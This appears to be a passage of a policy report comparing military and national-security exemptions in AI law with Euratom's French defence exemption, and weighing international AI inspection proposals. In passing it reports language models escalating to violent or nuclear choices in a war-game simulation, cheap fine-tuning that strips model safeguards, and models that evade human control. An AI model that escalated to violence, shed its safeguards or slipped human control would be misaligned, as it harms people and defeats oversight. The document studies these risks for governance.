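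The law is less clear about a model that a company trains only for a defence ministry. The drafters may have meant to exempt it, and the sentence on national powers might do so where national security is involved, but the main exemption does not mention models. A ministry that trained its own model would probably have no duties even without an exemption, because the duties begin when someone supplies a model commercially.

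### Who checks a claim of national security

Article 2 of the EU AI Act has no procedure for claiming the exemption. A company or agency judges for itself whether a system's purpose is exclusively military, and does not have to notify anyone. This resembles France's power to assign nuclear material to defence.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that the Commission and national authorities have to police the exemption until a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice. She expects their approaches to differ between countries. A national authority may also be reluctant to challenge its own government's claim.

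The Court has at least defined national security, which according to the Commission's guidelines means protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. It does not include road safety or the administration of justice. The Court also held in 2020 that a government is not exempt from EU law merely because it acts to protect national security. Judges could therefore examine whether a facial-recognition system at a border serves that purpose. In the Greenwich and Gibraltar cases on the Euratom treaty, by contrast, the Court asked only whether the nuclear energy was for military use.

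The Act does not define "military" or "defence". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected to similar uncertainty in an early draft. It asked whether the exemption would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which the final text leaves open. It also asked about systems that companies develop on their own initiative and market to governments only for military purposes. The final text exempts these systems.

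Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exemption conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling in which the Court limited the national-security exception to what governments do without involving private companies. The Act exempts private companies too, and she considers the case law superior to the Act. Her objection is weaker because the ruling stopped governments from avoiding rules that the EU had adopted, whereas here the EU's lawmakers chose not to adopt a rule. But her argument shows that the exemption has limited effects outside the Act. For example, EU data-protection law can still apply if an intelligence agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider collected.

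### National security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention commits its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Several countries outside Europe, including the United States and Japan, helped to negotiate it.

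Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption comes with the understanding that the activities respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence from the convention without any conditions.

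According to an explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), the drafters copied the defence clause from the organisation's founding statute. The report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, adds that international law still applies to military AI. It also says that any interference with human rights for national security must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The national security exemption applies to an activity only as far as it protects national security, so the convention still applies to a system's other uses. It also applies to ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

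Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption", a description that better fits the defence clause. It also misquotes the provision as covering "national interests", which would be much broader than national security interests. The European Commission (2025) blurred the distinction between the two clauses when it described national-security activities as "excluded from the scope" of the convention, although the treaty lets each party decide whether to exclude them.

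Each party decides for itself which activities protect its national security, and Article 3 of the convention does not require it to inform the others. By contrast, each party must submit a declaration explaining how it will deal with the risks from private companies' AI, and the Secretary General passes this on to the other parties. A government may therefore know more about how another party regulates private companies' AI than about which of that party's agencies are exempt.

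Courts can still review some of what those agencies do. Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, so members of the Council of Europe remain liable if a security service's use of AI violates someone's rights. This liability helps only people who find out what the service did, and it does not extend to parties from outside Europe, though they may have other human-rights obligations.

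### Exemptions in twenty other jurisdictions

Defence exemptions are common well beyond these two texts. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that regulate general-purpose AI but have no company at the frontier of developing it. The sample includes Brazil, France, India, Kenya and the EU, and covers rules published by 30 July 2026.

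This study of twenty jurisdictions excludes defence and national security. According to the study, exemptions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample, and the separate rules for these fields are often unpublished. When a full search found no civil rule on a subject, the researchers could record that as a finding, but a defence document they could not find might be secret or might not exist. The study does not count the exemptions, so it does not establish how many of the twenty jurisdictions have one.

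Their findings on civil rules suggest that many of these exemptions currently make little difference, because most of the sample has few binding rules for a military developer to be exempt from. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded were in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model. The exemptions will matter more if governments tighten the civil rules without changing the wording of the exemptions.

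### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any such developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

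The definition leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exemption by amendment, along with other changes that narrowed the bill. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, contain the same exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor signed them on 27 March 2026 to align the law with California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

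These laws exempt a type of risk, so selling to the armed forces does not by itself exempt a developer. The developer still has to consider whether its model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not what the federal government might lawfully do with the model. The exemption does not cover foreign armies, and it applies only if the government's activity is lawful, which a court could in principle decide.

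SB 53's exemption has less effect on incident reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and two of the four types do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. These are loss of control over a model, and theft of or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), when either results in death or injury. On these definitions, a developer would have to report such an incident even if the model was being used for military work, though federal secrecy law might prevent the report.

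SB 53 also lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security. They must keep the full version for five years. They must also describe and justify what they removed, as far as the security concern allows, so readers can see that something is missing. Advocate General Geelhoed proposed a similar compromise in the Greenwich case.

State legislators had good reason to leave federal activity alone, because states have little power to regulate the federal government. Congress does have that power, so the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals before it in late 2026 could bind the armed forces as well as AI companies if Congress wanted them to.

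Where the law exempts military users, a supplier can still set conditions by contract. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was in dispute with the US Department of Defense over limits on how the military could use its models. Such limits resemble the peaceful-use obligations that uranium suppliers impose on France, but they are harder to enforce. No inspectors like Euratom's monitor an AI company's military customers, and in this case the customer was also part of the government that regulates Anthropic.

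### The case for exemptions

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the lawmakers' reasons for the exemption. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone, and the lawmakers considered international law a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. They also cited the special operational needs of security agencies and the national rules that already apply to those agencies.

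The argument from legal powers is the strongest. An organisation cannot regulate what its members have not given it authority over, which also explains why the Council of Europe excluded defence from its AI convention. But this does not explain the convention's exemption for national security, which Vogiatzoglou finds hard to justify because the Council's human-rights convention covers national security. The AI convention's requirement to respect human rights only partly answers her objection, since it repeats duties that most parties already had.

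International law is less convincing as a substitute for regulation. The laws of war restrict which targets a commander may attack, but they do not provide an outside inspector to test targeting software before an army buys it. They also barely apply to much of the software an army uses, such as programs that schedule repairs or sort medical records.

Secrecy is a good reason to limit what a regulator publishes, and sometimes what it sees, but not to exempt a system from every duty. A defence ministry could tell a regulator which commercial models it used without saying what it used them for, just as Bourgès-Maunoury was willing to declare quantities of fissile material. Even a list of models might be sensitive if an adversary could look for weaknesses in them, so the regulator would have to keep it confidential.

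Another argument for these exemptions is that governments already answer to their own parliaments and courts for what their armed forces do, and that a civil regulator might delay urgent work it doesn't understand. The argument is reasonable for a country's own citizens, but national oversight gives other countries little assurance. West Germany had the same problem with the French exemption in Euratom.

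### The case against exemptions

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists the EU AI Act's exclusion of purely military systems among the gaps that lawmakers should revisit. It also counts an AI arms race among the technology's main political risks. The exclusion is odd, since the Act can require a company to document software that sorts job applications but not software that selects targets.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it is mainly a law about the EU's internal market. Its requirements for documentation and accuracy might make a targeting system more reliable but would not prevent an arms race. Preventing one would take a treaty with countries outside the EU. The reply is fair, but defenders who make it concede that the most dangerous uses need rules the Act does not supply.

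Critics also worry that governments will use the exemption for ordinary policing. Vogiatzoglou reports fears that governments will invoke national security in border management, and she cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent. The Court distinguishes threats to national security from threats to public security partly by how serious and specific they are. That test is hard to apply to AI because a company has to decide what its product is for before anyone knows which threats the buyer will use it against.

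Systems with several uses should cause fewer problems, because Recital 24 brings them under the Act. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find it profitable to build a separate version purely for national security. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, since security agencies depend heavily on commercial suppliers, and a supplier can sell one compliant system to everyone.

But she may overestimate the cost of a separate version. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a company can sell the same trained model in different markets and change only the documentation. Most of the expense is in building the model, so it costs little to offer some customers less paperwork. Christoph was comparing the EU with other markets, but a company could do the same with civil and military customers. It would build one model and use it in both a compliant product for hospitals and a separate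 product sold only to armies.

### Euratom's middle category

The Euratom regulation divides French defence work into three categories, and AI law has close counterparts for only two of them:

| Euratom category | Nearest case in AI | Treatment in AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to defence | A system sold or used only for military purposes | Exempt from the EU AI Act and outside the Council of Europe convention |
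| Liable to be assigned | A civil system that an army may adopt later | Civil rules apply until then, with no special procedure |
| Mixed plant | A system with civil and military customers at the same time | The EU AI Act binds the supplier, and the convention covers the civil uses |

For material liable to be assigned to defence, France and the Commission must agree in advance on what operators report. None of the AI laws has an equivalent. The EU AI Act comes closest, because Recital 24 covers changes between military and civil use. A military system must comply with the Act before the police or a hospital can use it, but when an army adopts a civil system, the army's use is exempt and nobody has to tell the regulator. By contrast, if plutonium leaves an ordinary civil store for defence, the operator's monthly report shows the reduction.

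The missing notice matters less for AI in one way, because software can be copied. Plutonium that France assigns to defence leaves the civil stock, but a civil AI model stays on the market after an army copies it. A regulator that has studied the civil model already knows a good deal about the army's copy. Regulators can therefore learn more about military AI from civil oversight than Euratom can learn about French weapons from its inspections.

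That knowledge becomes less useful once the army changes its copy. Further training can give a model new abilities or remove its safeguards, and the EU exemption applies "with or without modification". Accounting records would not show the change, because the civil version would still be there.

The closest AI counterpart to material liable to be assigned may be a powerful model that a company has built but not released. The company could sell it to the public, supply it only to a defence ministry, or keep it. The EU AI Act generally does not apply to a model's development before it goes on the market. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can therefore learn something about such a model before its developer chooses a customer, although the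 summaries need not cover what the federal government might lawfully do with it.

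## Whether an international AI authority could leave military systems out

No international body inspects AI systems the way Euratom inspects nuclear material, but researchers have proposed several. Anyone designing one has to decide whether its inspectors' authority should extend to defence, the question that divided the six governments in 1956.

### What the proposals would cover

*International governance of civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), an early proposal that dealt only with civilian AI, called for an International AI Organisation that would certify countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens this organisation to the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping. Belfield's own proposal is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor companies and data centres itself.

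*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint developer instead of an inspectorate. The plan, hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too few resources to keep up with the United States and China on their own. The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty that would stop work towards AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks.

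| Proposal | What the body would inspect or hold | What states would keep | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Inspects how countries regulate civilian AI | Control over their own companies and armed forces | Left out |
| Belfield | Inspects the largest training runs and data centres | Their models, and the content of their computations | No exemption stated |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Holds jointly trained models, inspects nothing | Use of the models on terms the members agree | An expected benefit |
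| Scher and colleagues | Inspects all but small clusters of AI chips, and can demand copies of models | Ownership of chips, older models and small training runs | Bound by the same limits |

Certifying countries would suit an authority with a civilian mandate, because judging laws and regulators gives it little reason to enter a military base. But other countries would learn nothing from the certificate about what AI the certified country's defence ministry was training.

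The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further "any military purpose". The agency Belfield proposes would instead have to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". That test does not depend on whether a model is military, so a well-secured military model could pass and a carelessly developed civilian one could fail. Belfield does not explain how inspectors would work at a defence site, and the proposed limits on inspections are meant to protect trade secrets.

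The agency's main sanction would be a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would refuse to export the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet its standards. This should work well against countries that have to import chips, but would be weaker against the United States, which leads the existing export controls and has the largest AI industry.

The blueprint for bridge powers proposes a project similar to the shared enrichment plant that France wanted in the 1950s. Members would pool chips, researchers and data, and the blueprint predicts that this would strengthen their military capabilities. It also warns against basing defence planning on models that a foreign supplier can withdraw or restrict, and notes that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. Bourgès-Maunoury made much the same complaint about American uranium. West Germany did not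 want to pay for a plant that would help arm France, and some bridge powers may be similarly unwilling to help arm their partners.

The founders could still set conditions, because the blueprint leaves open how members would get access. If a central operator ran the models, it could record how each member used them. If the partnership instead gave members the weights under licence, it would have to trust them to comply or set up an inspectorate after all.

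Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would promise not to carry out any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and not to allow anyone else in its jurisdiction to do so. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

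The draft's articles on training and chip sites contain no military exemption, but they allow exceptions for activities that the treaty's technical body considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. In the commentary, the drafters expect some training data to be classified and propose supervised, logged access to it, so they seem to have had government projects in mind.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also applies its limits to chips and the size of training runs. Unlike Euratom's exemption, these limits would not depend on purpose, so they would apply equally to an army and a hospital.

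### How far AI resembles fissile material

Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, since both need scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. If past trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100 chips. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each export-controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59. Inspectors should therefore be able to find a very large training run at least as easily as an enrichment plant.

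The comparison is much weaker for the finished model, because copying its weights leaves no gap in the accounts. Scher and colleagues accept that copies cannot be recalled. They count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their draft's training limit by mid-2025. Developers had already released the weights of many of these models, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them and restricts only further training.

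Chip time is more like plutonium, because an hour a chip spends on one job cannot be used for another. Inspectors could compare the hours a cluster had available with the hours its operator declared, much as Euratom compares kilograms of nuclear material.

Euratom's exemption begins when a state starts special processing for defence, but AI training has no obvious equivalent point. A general model may have no fixed purpose when its developer trains it, and the same run can produce skills that both a hospital and an army want. If the exemption applied from the start of training, a state could claim it for almost any general model. If it applied only once the army began adapting the model, inspectors would see the main training run but miss the changes that made the model dangerous.

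Those changes can cost very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that removed a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples could still remove safeguards within minutes. Teaching a model new military skills would normally take more work than that, but far less than training it from scratch. Similarly, enriching power-station fuel to weapons grade takes far less work than starting from natural uranium.

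A data centre can also change its purpose much faster than a reprocessing plant. Its operator can stop one job and start another within minutes, with no leftover plutonium to clear from pipes, so a yearly stocktaking like Euratom's would show very little. Continuous monitoring would work better, but some versions could not distinguish civil from military work. For example, one method that Belfield describes would show an auditor only whether a chip was in use.

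In both nuclear and AI governance, a military exemption may leave out the most dangerous use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to develop military applications of frontier models. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played military or foreign-policy decision-makers in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. The simulation is weak evidence about real armies, which need not let a model make such decisions. The models are now old, but a later study of 12 newer ones had similar results.

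Scher and colleagues worry that training advanced AI is dangerous whoever does it and for whatever purpose. France's partners could accept French bombs because an allied government controlled them. But if a government lost control of a superintelligent military system, its allies would be in as much danger as its enemies. A military exemption may therefore be tolerable in a body that mainly sets safety standards for products, but it could defeat the purpose of an agreement to prevent superintelligence.

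### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Many researchers think nuclear institutions are a poor model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and collects the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, and it develops quickly and unpredictably. Private organisations do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks.

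The objection about private companies is weaker against Euratom than against treaties that deal only with states, because Euratom's rules bind plant operators directly and its founders expected private companies to use much of the material. The objection about speed is more serious. France and the Commission took until 2025 to agree on a rule for inspecting old defence plants during dismantling, and an AI rule that took as long to agree would be many generations of models out of date.

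Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Researchers have no comparable test to show from a model's weights what harm the model could do. Euratom's inspectors also depend on declarations about what plutonium is for, but they can at least establish how much there is.

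Belfield responds to the objection about software by arguing that training requires large physical installations, which inspectors can monitor. This is a good answer if the danger lies in training a new model, but it does not address copies of existing models. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for huge data centres.

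Hatz defends the comparison between nuclear technology and AI on other grounds. In her review, researchers also use nuclear history to describe strategic problems more precisely, to identify policies that would fail for AI, and to get ambitious proposals considered. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Euratom is useful mainly for identifying policies that would fail, because the reasons its material accounts would not work for model weights show what a different system would have to record.

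### A civilian cluster and a military model

Suppose a government owns a cluster of 100,000 H100s that an international authority inspects under rules like Euratom's. The government trains a general model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes a little over three weeks if the chips run at half their maximum speed. It then assigns the model to defence. The defence ministry copies the weights to its own site and trains the copy further on secret data, which takes another 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about 28 hours on 1,000 H100s.

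| Step | What the authority would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The civil cluster trains the model | The chips and running time, and the model's abilities if inspectors may test it | Whether the government already plans a military use |
| The government assigns the model to defence | Nothing, unless operators have to report copies | The transfer |
| The ministry trains its copy further | Nothing | New abilities and missing safeguards |
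| The army uses the model | Nothing | How it uses the model, and any accidents |
| A civil agency adopts the army's version | The model, if the agency declares it | The secret data and training behind it |

The authority could require operators to log and report each copy of a model, but once the defence ministry had one, it could make as many more as it liked, and accounts like Euratom's would still balance. Belfield discusses a related problem in a plan for the United States and its allies to train models jointly. If licensed organisations in member countries received the weights, someone would have to check that those organisations did not pass the weights on or give the model dangerous abilities. Such checks would not cover an exempt defence ministry.

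Testing the civil model would still be of some use to the inspectors. If they found that the model could help design a biological weapon, they would know that the ministry's copy had started with that ability.

The government might instead run a secret job on the civil cluster. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 54 million, the other 18 million would be enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the same speed. That is three times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes a model carries systemic risk. The authority would notice the gap, but it could not inquire further if the government were allowed to say that the time had gone to defence and give no details, as France can when it assigns plutonium to defence.

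Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the original training run would be illegal, at 100 times the limit. The ministry's 1,000 chips would have to be in a declared facility and on a register that the government updates at least every 90 days. Even the 28 hours of further training would need the inspectors' approval.

Supplier conditions, the main legal limit on France's freedom to assign material, would also work differently for AI. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 chips came from a foreign supplier who required peaceful use of both the chips and any model trained on them. If 60% of the uranium in a mixed batch came under such a condition, Euratom's proportionality principle would apply the condition to 60% of the resulting plutonium and leave 40% free. A model can't be divided this way, so the condition would have to cover all of it or none. If it covered the whole model, a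 chip supplier could have more control than a uranium supplier has. Belfield's chip agreement makes exports depend on meeting the agency's safety standards, not on peaceful use.

### Whether states would accept full coverage

Supporters of a civilian-only body can argue that governments will not accept one that also covers military systems. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. Finke is writing about how an AI agreement should end, but the argument applies equally to military inspections.

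Nuclear history offers some support for leaving military systems out. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in the 1940s, an international organisation would have had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One explanation Hatz cites is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Euratom, by contrast, was established, and France would probably have refused the treaty without some exemption.

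A narrow mandate can also grow. Belfield notes that the IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Euratom is a less encouraging precedent, because the 1976 regulation and the Court's later rulings widened its defence exemption.

States have accepted inspection of military sites under other treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare all their chemical weapons production facilities and open them to inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that members have declared 97 and verifiably destroyed most of them. The American-Soviet START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Military secrecy therefore does not make inspection impossible. But these governments had already decided to give up the weapon or limit its numbers, and few governments have done so for military AI.

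An agreement can be partial without exempting all military activity. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect, so it restricted military testing as far as the parties could verify it. An AI agreement could similarly cover every training run above a certain size, including military ones, and leave smaller runs and most uses alone.

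A right to leave could also make full coverage more acceptable. Finke recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Euratom's founders instead created a Community of unlimited duration and exempted defence. However, under Finke's exit clause, other states would have only four months to respond if a rival left.

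The main argument against a military exemption is that states would relabel dangerous work as military to escape inspection. A government that found the civil rules too strict could move a project to its defence ministry. France kept Euratom's inspectors out of Marcoule by declaring the site military, and it did serve the weapons programme. Almost any advanced general AI model has military uses, so a government could also truthfully call one a defence project, and an outside body would have trouble proving otherwise.

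Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive users towards places with little oversight, and provides indirect evidence from chip smuggling. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of them between October 2024 and May 2025. Smugglers risk prison, whereas a government that relabelled a system as military to use a defence exemption would be acting within the rules, so relabelling should be easier than smuggling.

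An exemption that covered only systems with an exclusively military purpose, as the EU AI Act's does, would discourage companies from relabelling civil systems as military, because they would have to give up their civil customers. Belfield expects a single frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continue, and few companies could earn that back from military customers alone. A government that paid for the project itself would not need to earn the money back.

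A government could also have a model trained as a defence project and release a civil version later. Inspection of the civil version would begin only at its release. That might be early enough to find ordinary product faults, but it would be too late if training had already produced a system its developers could not control.
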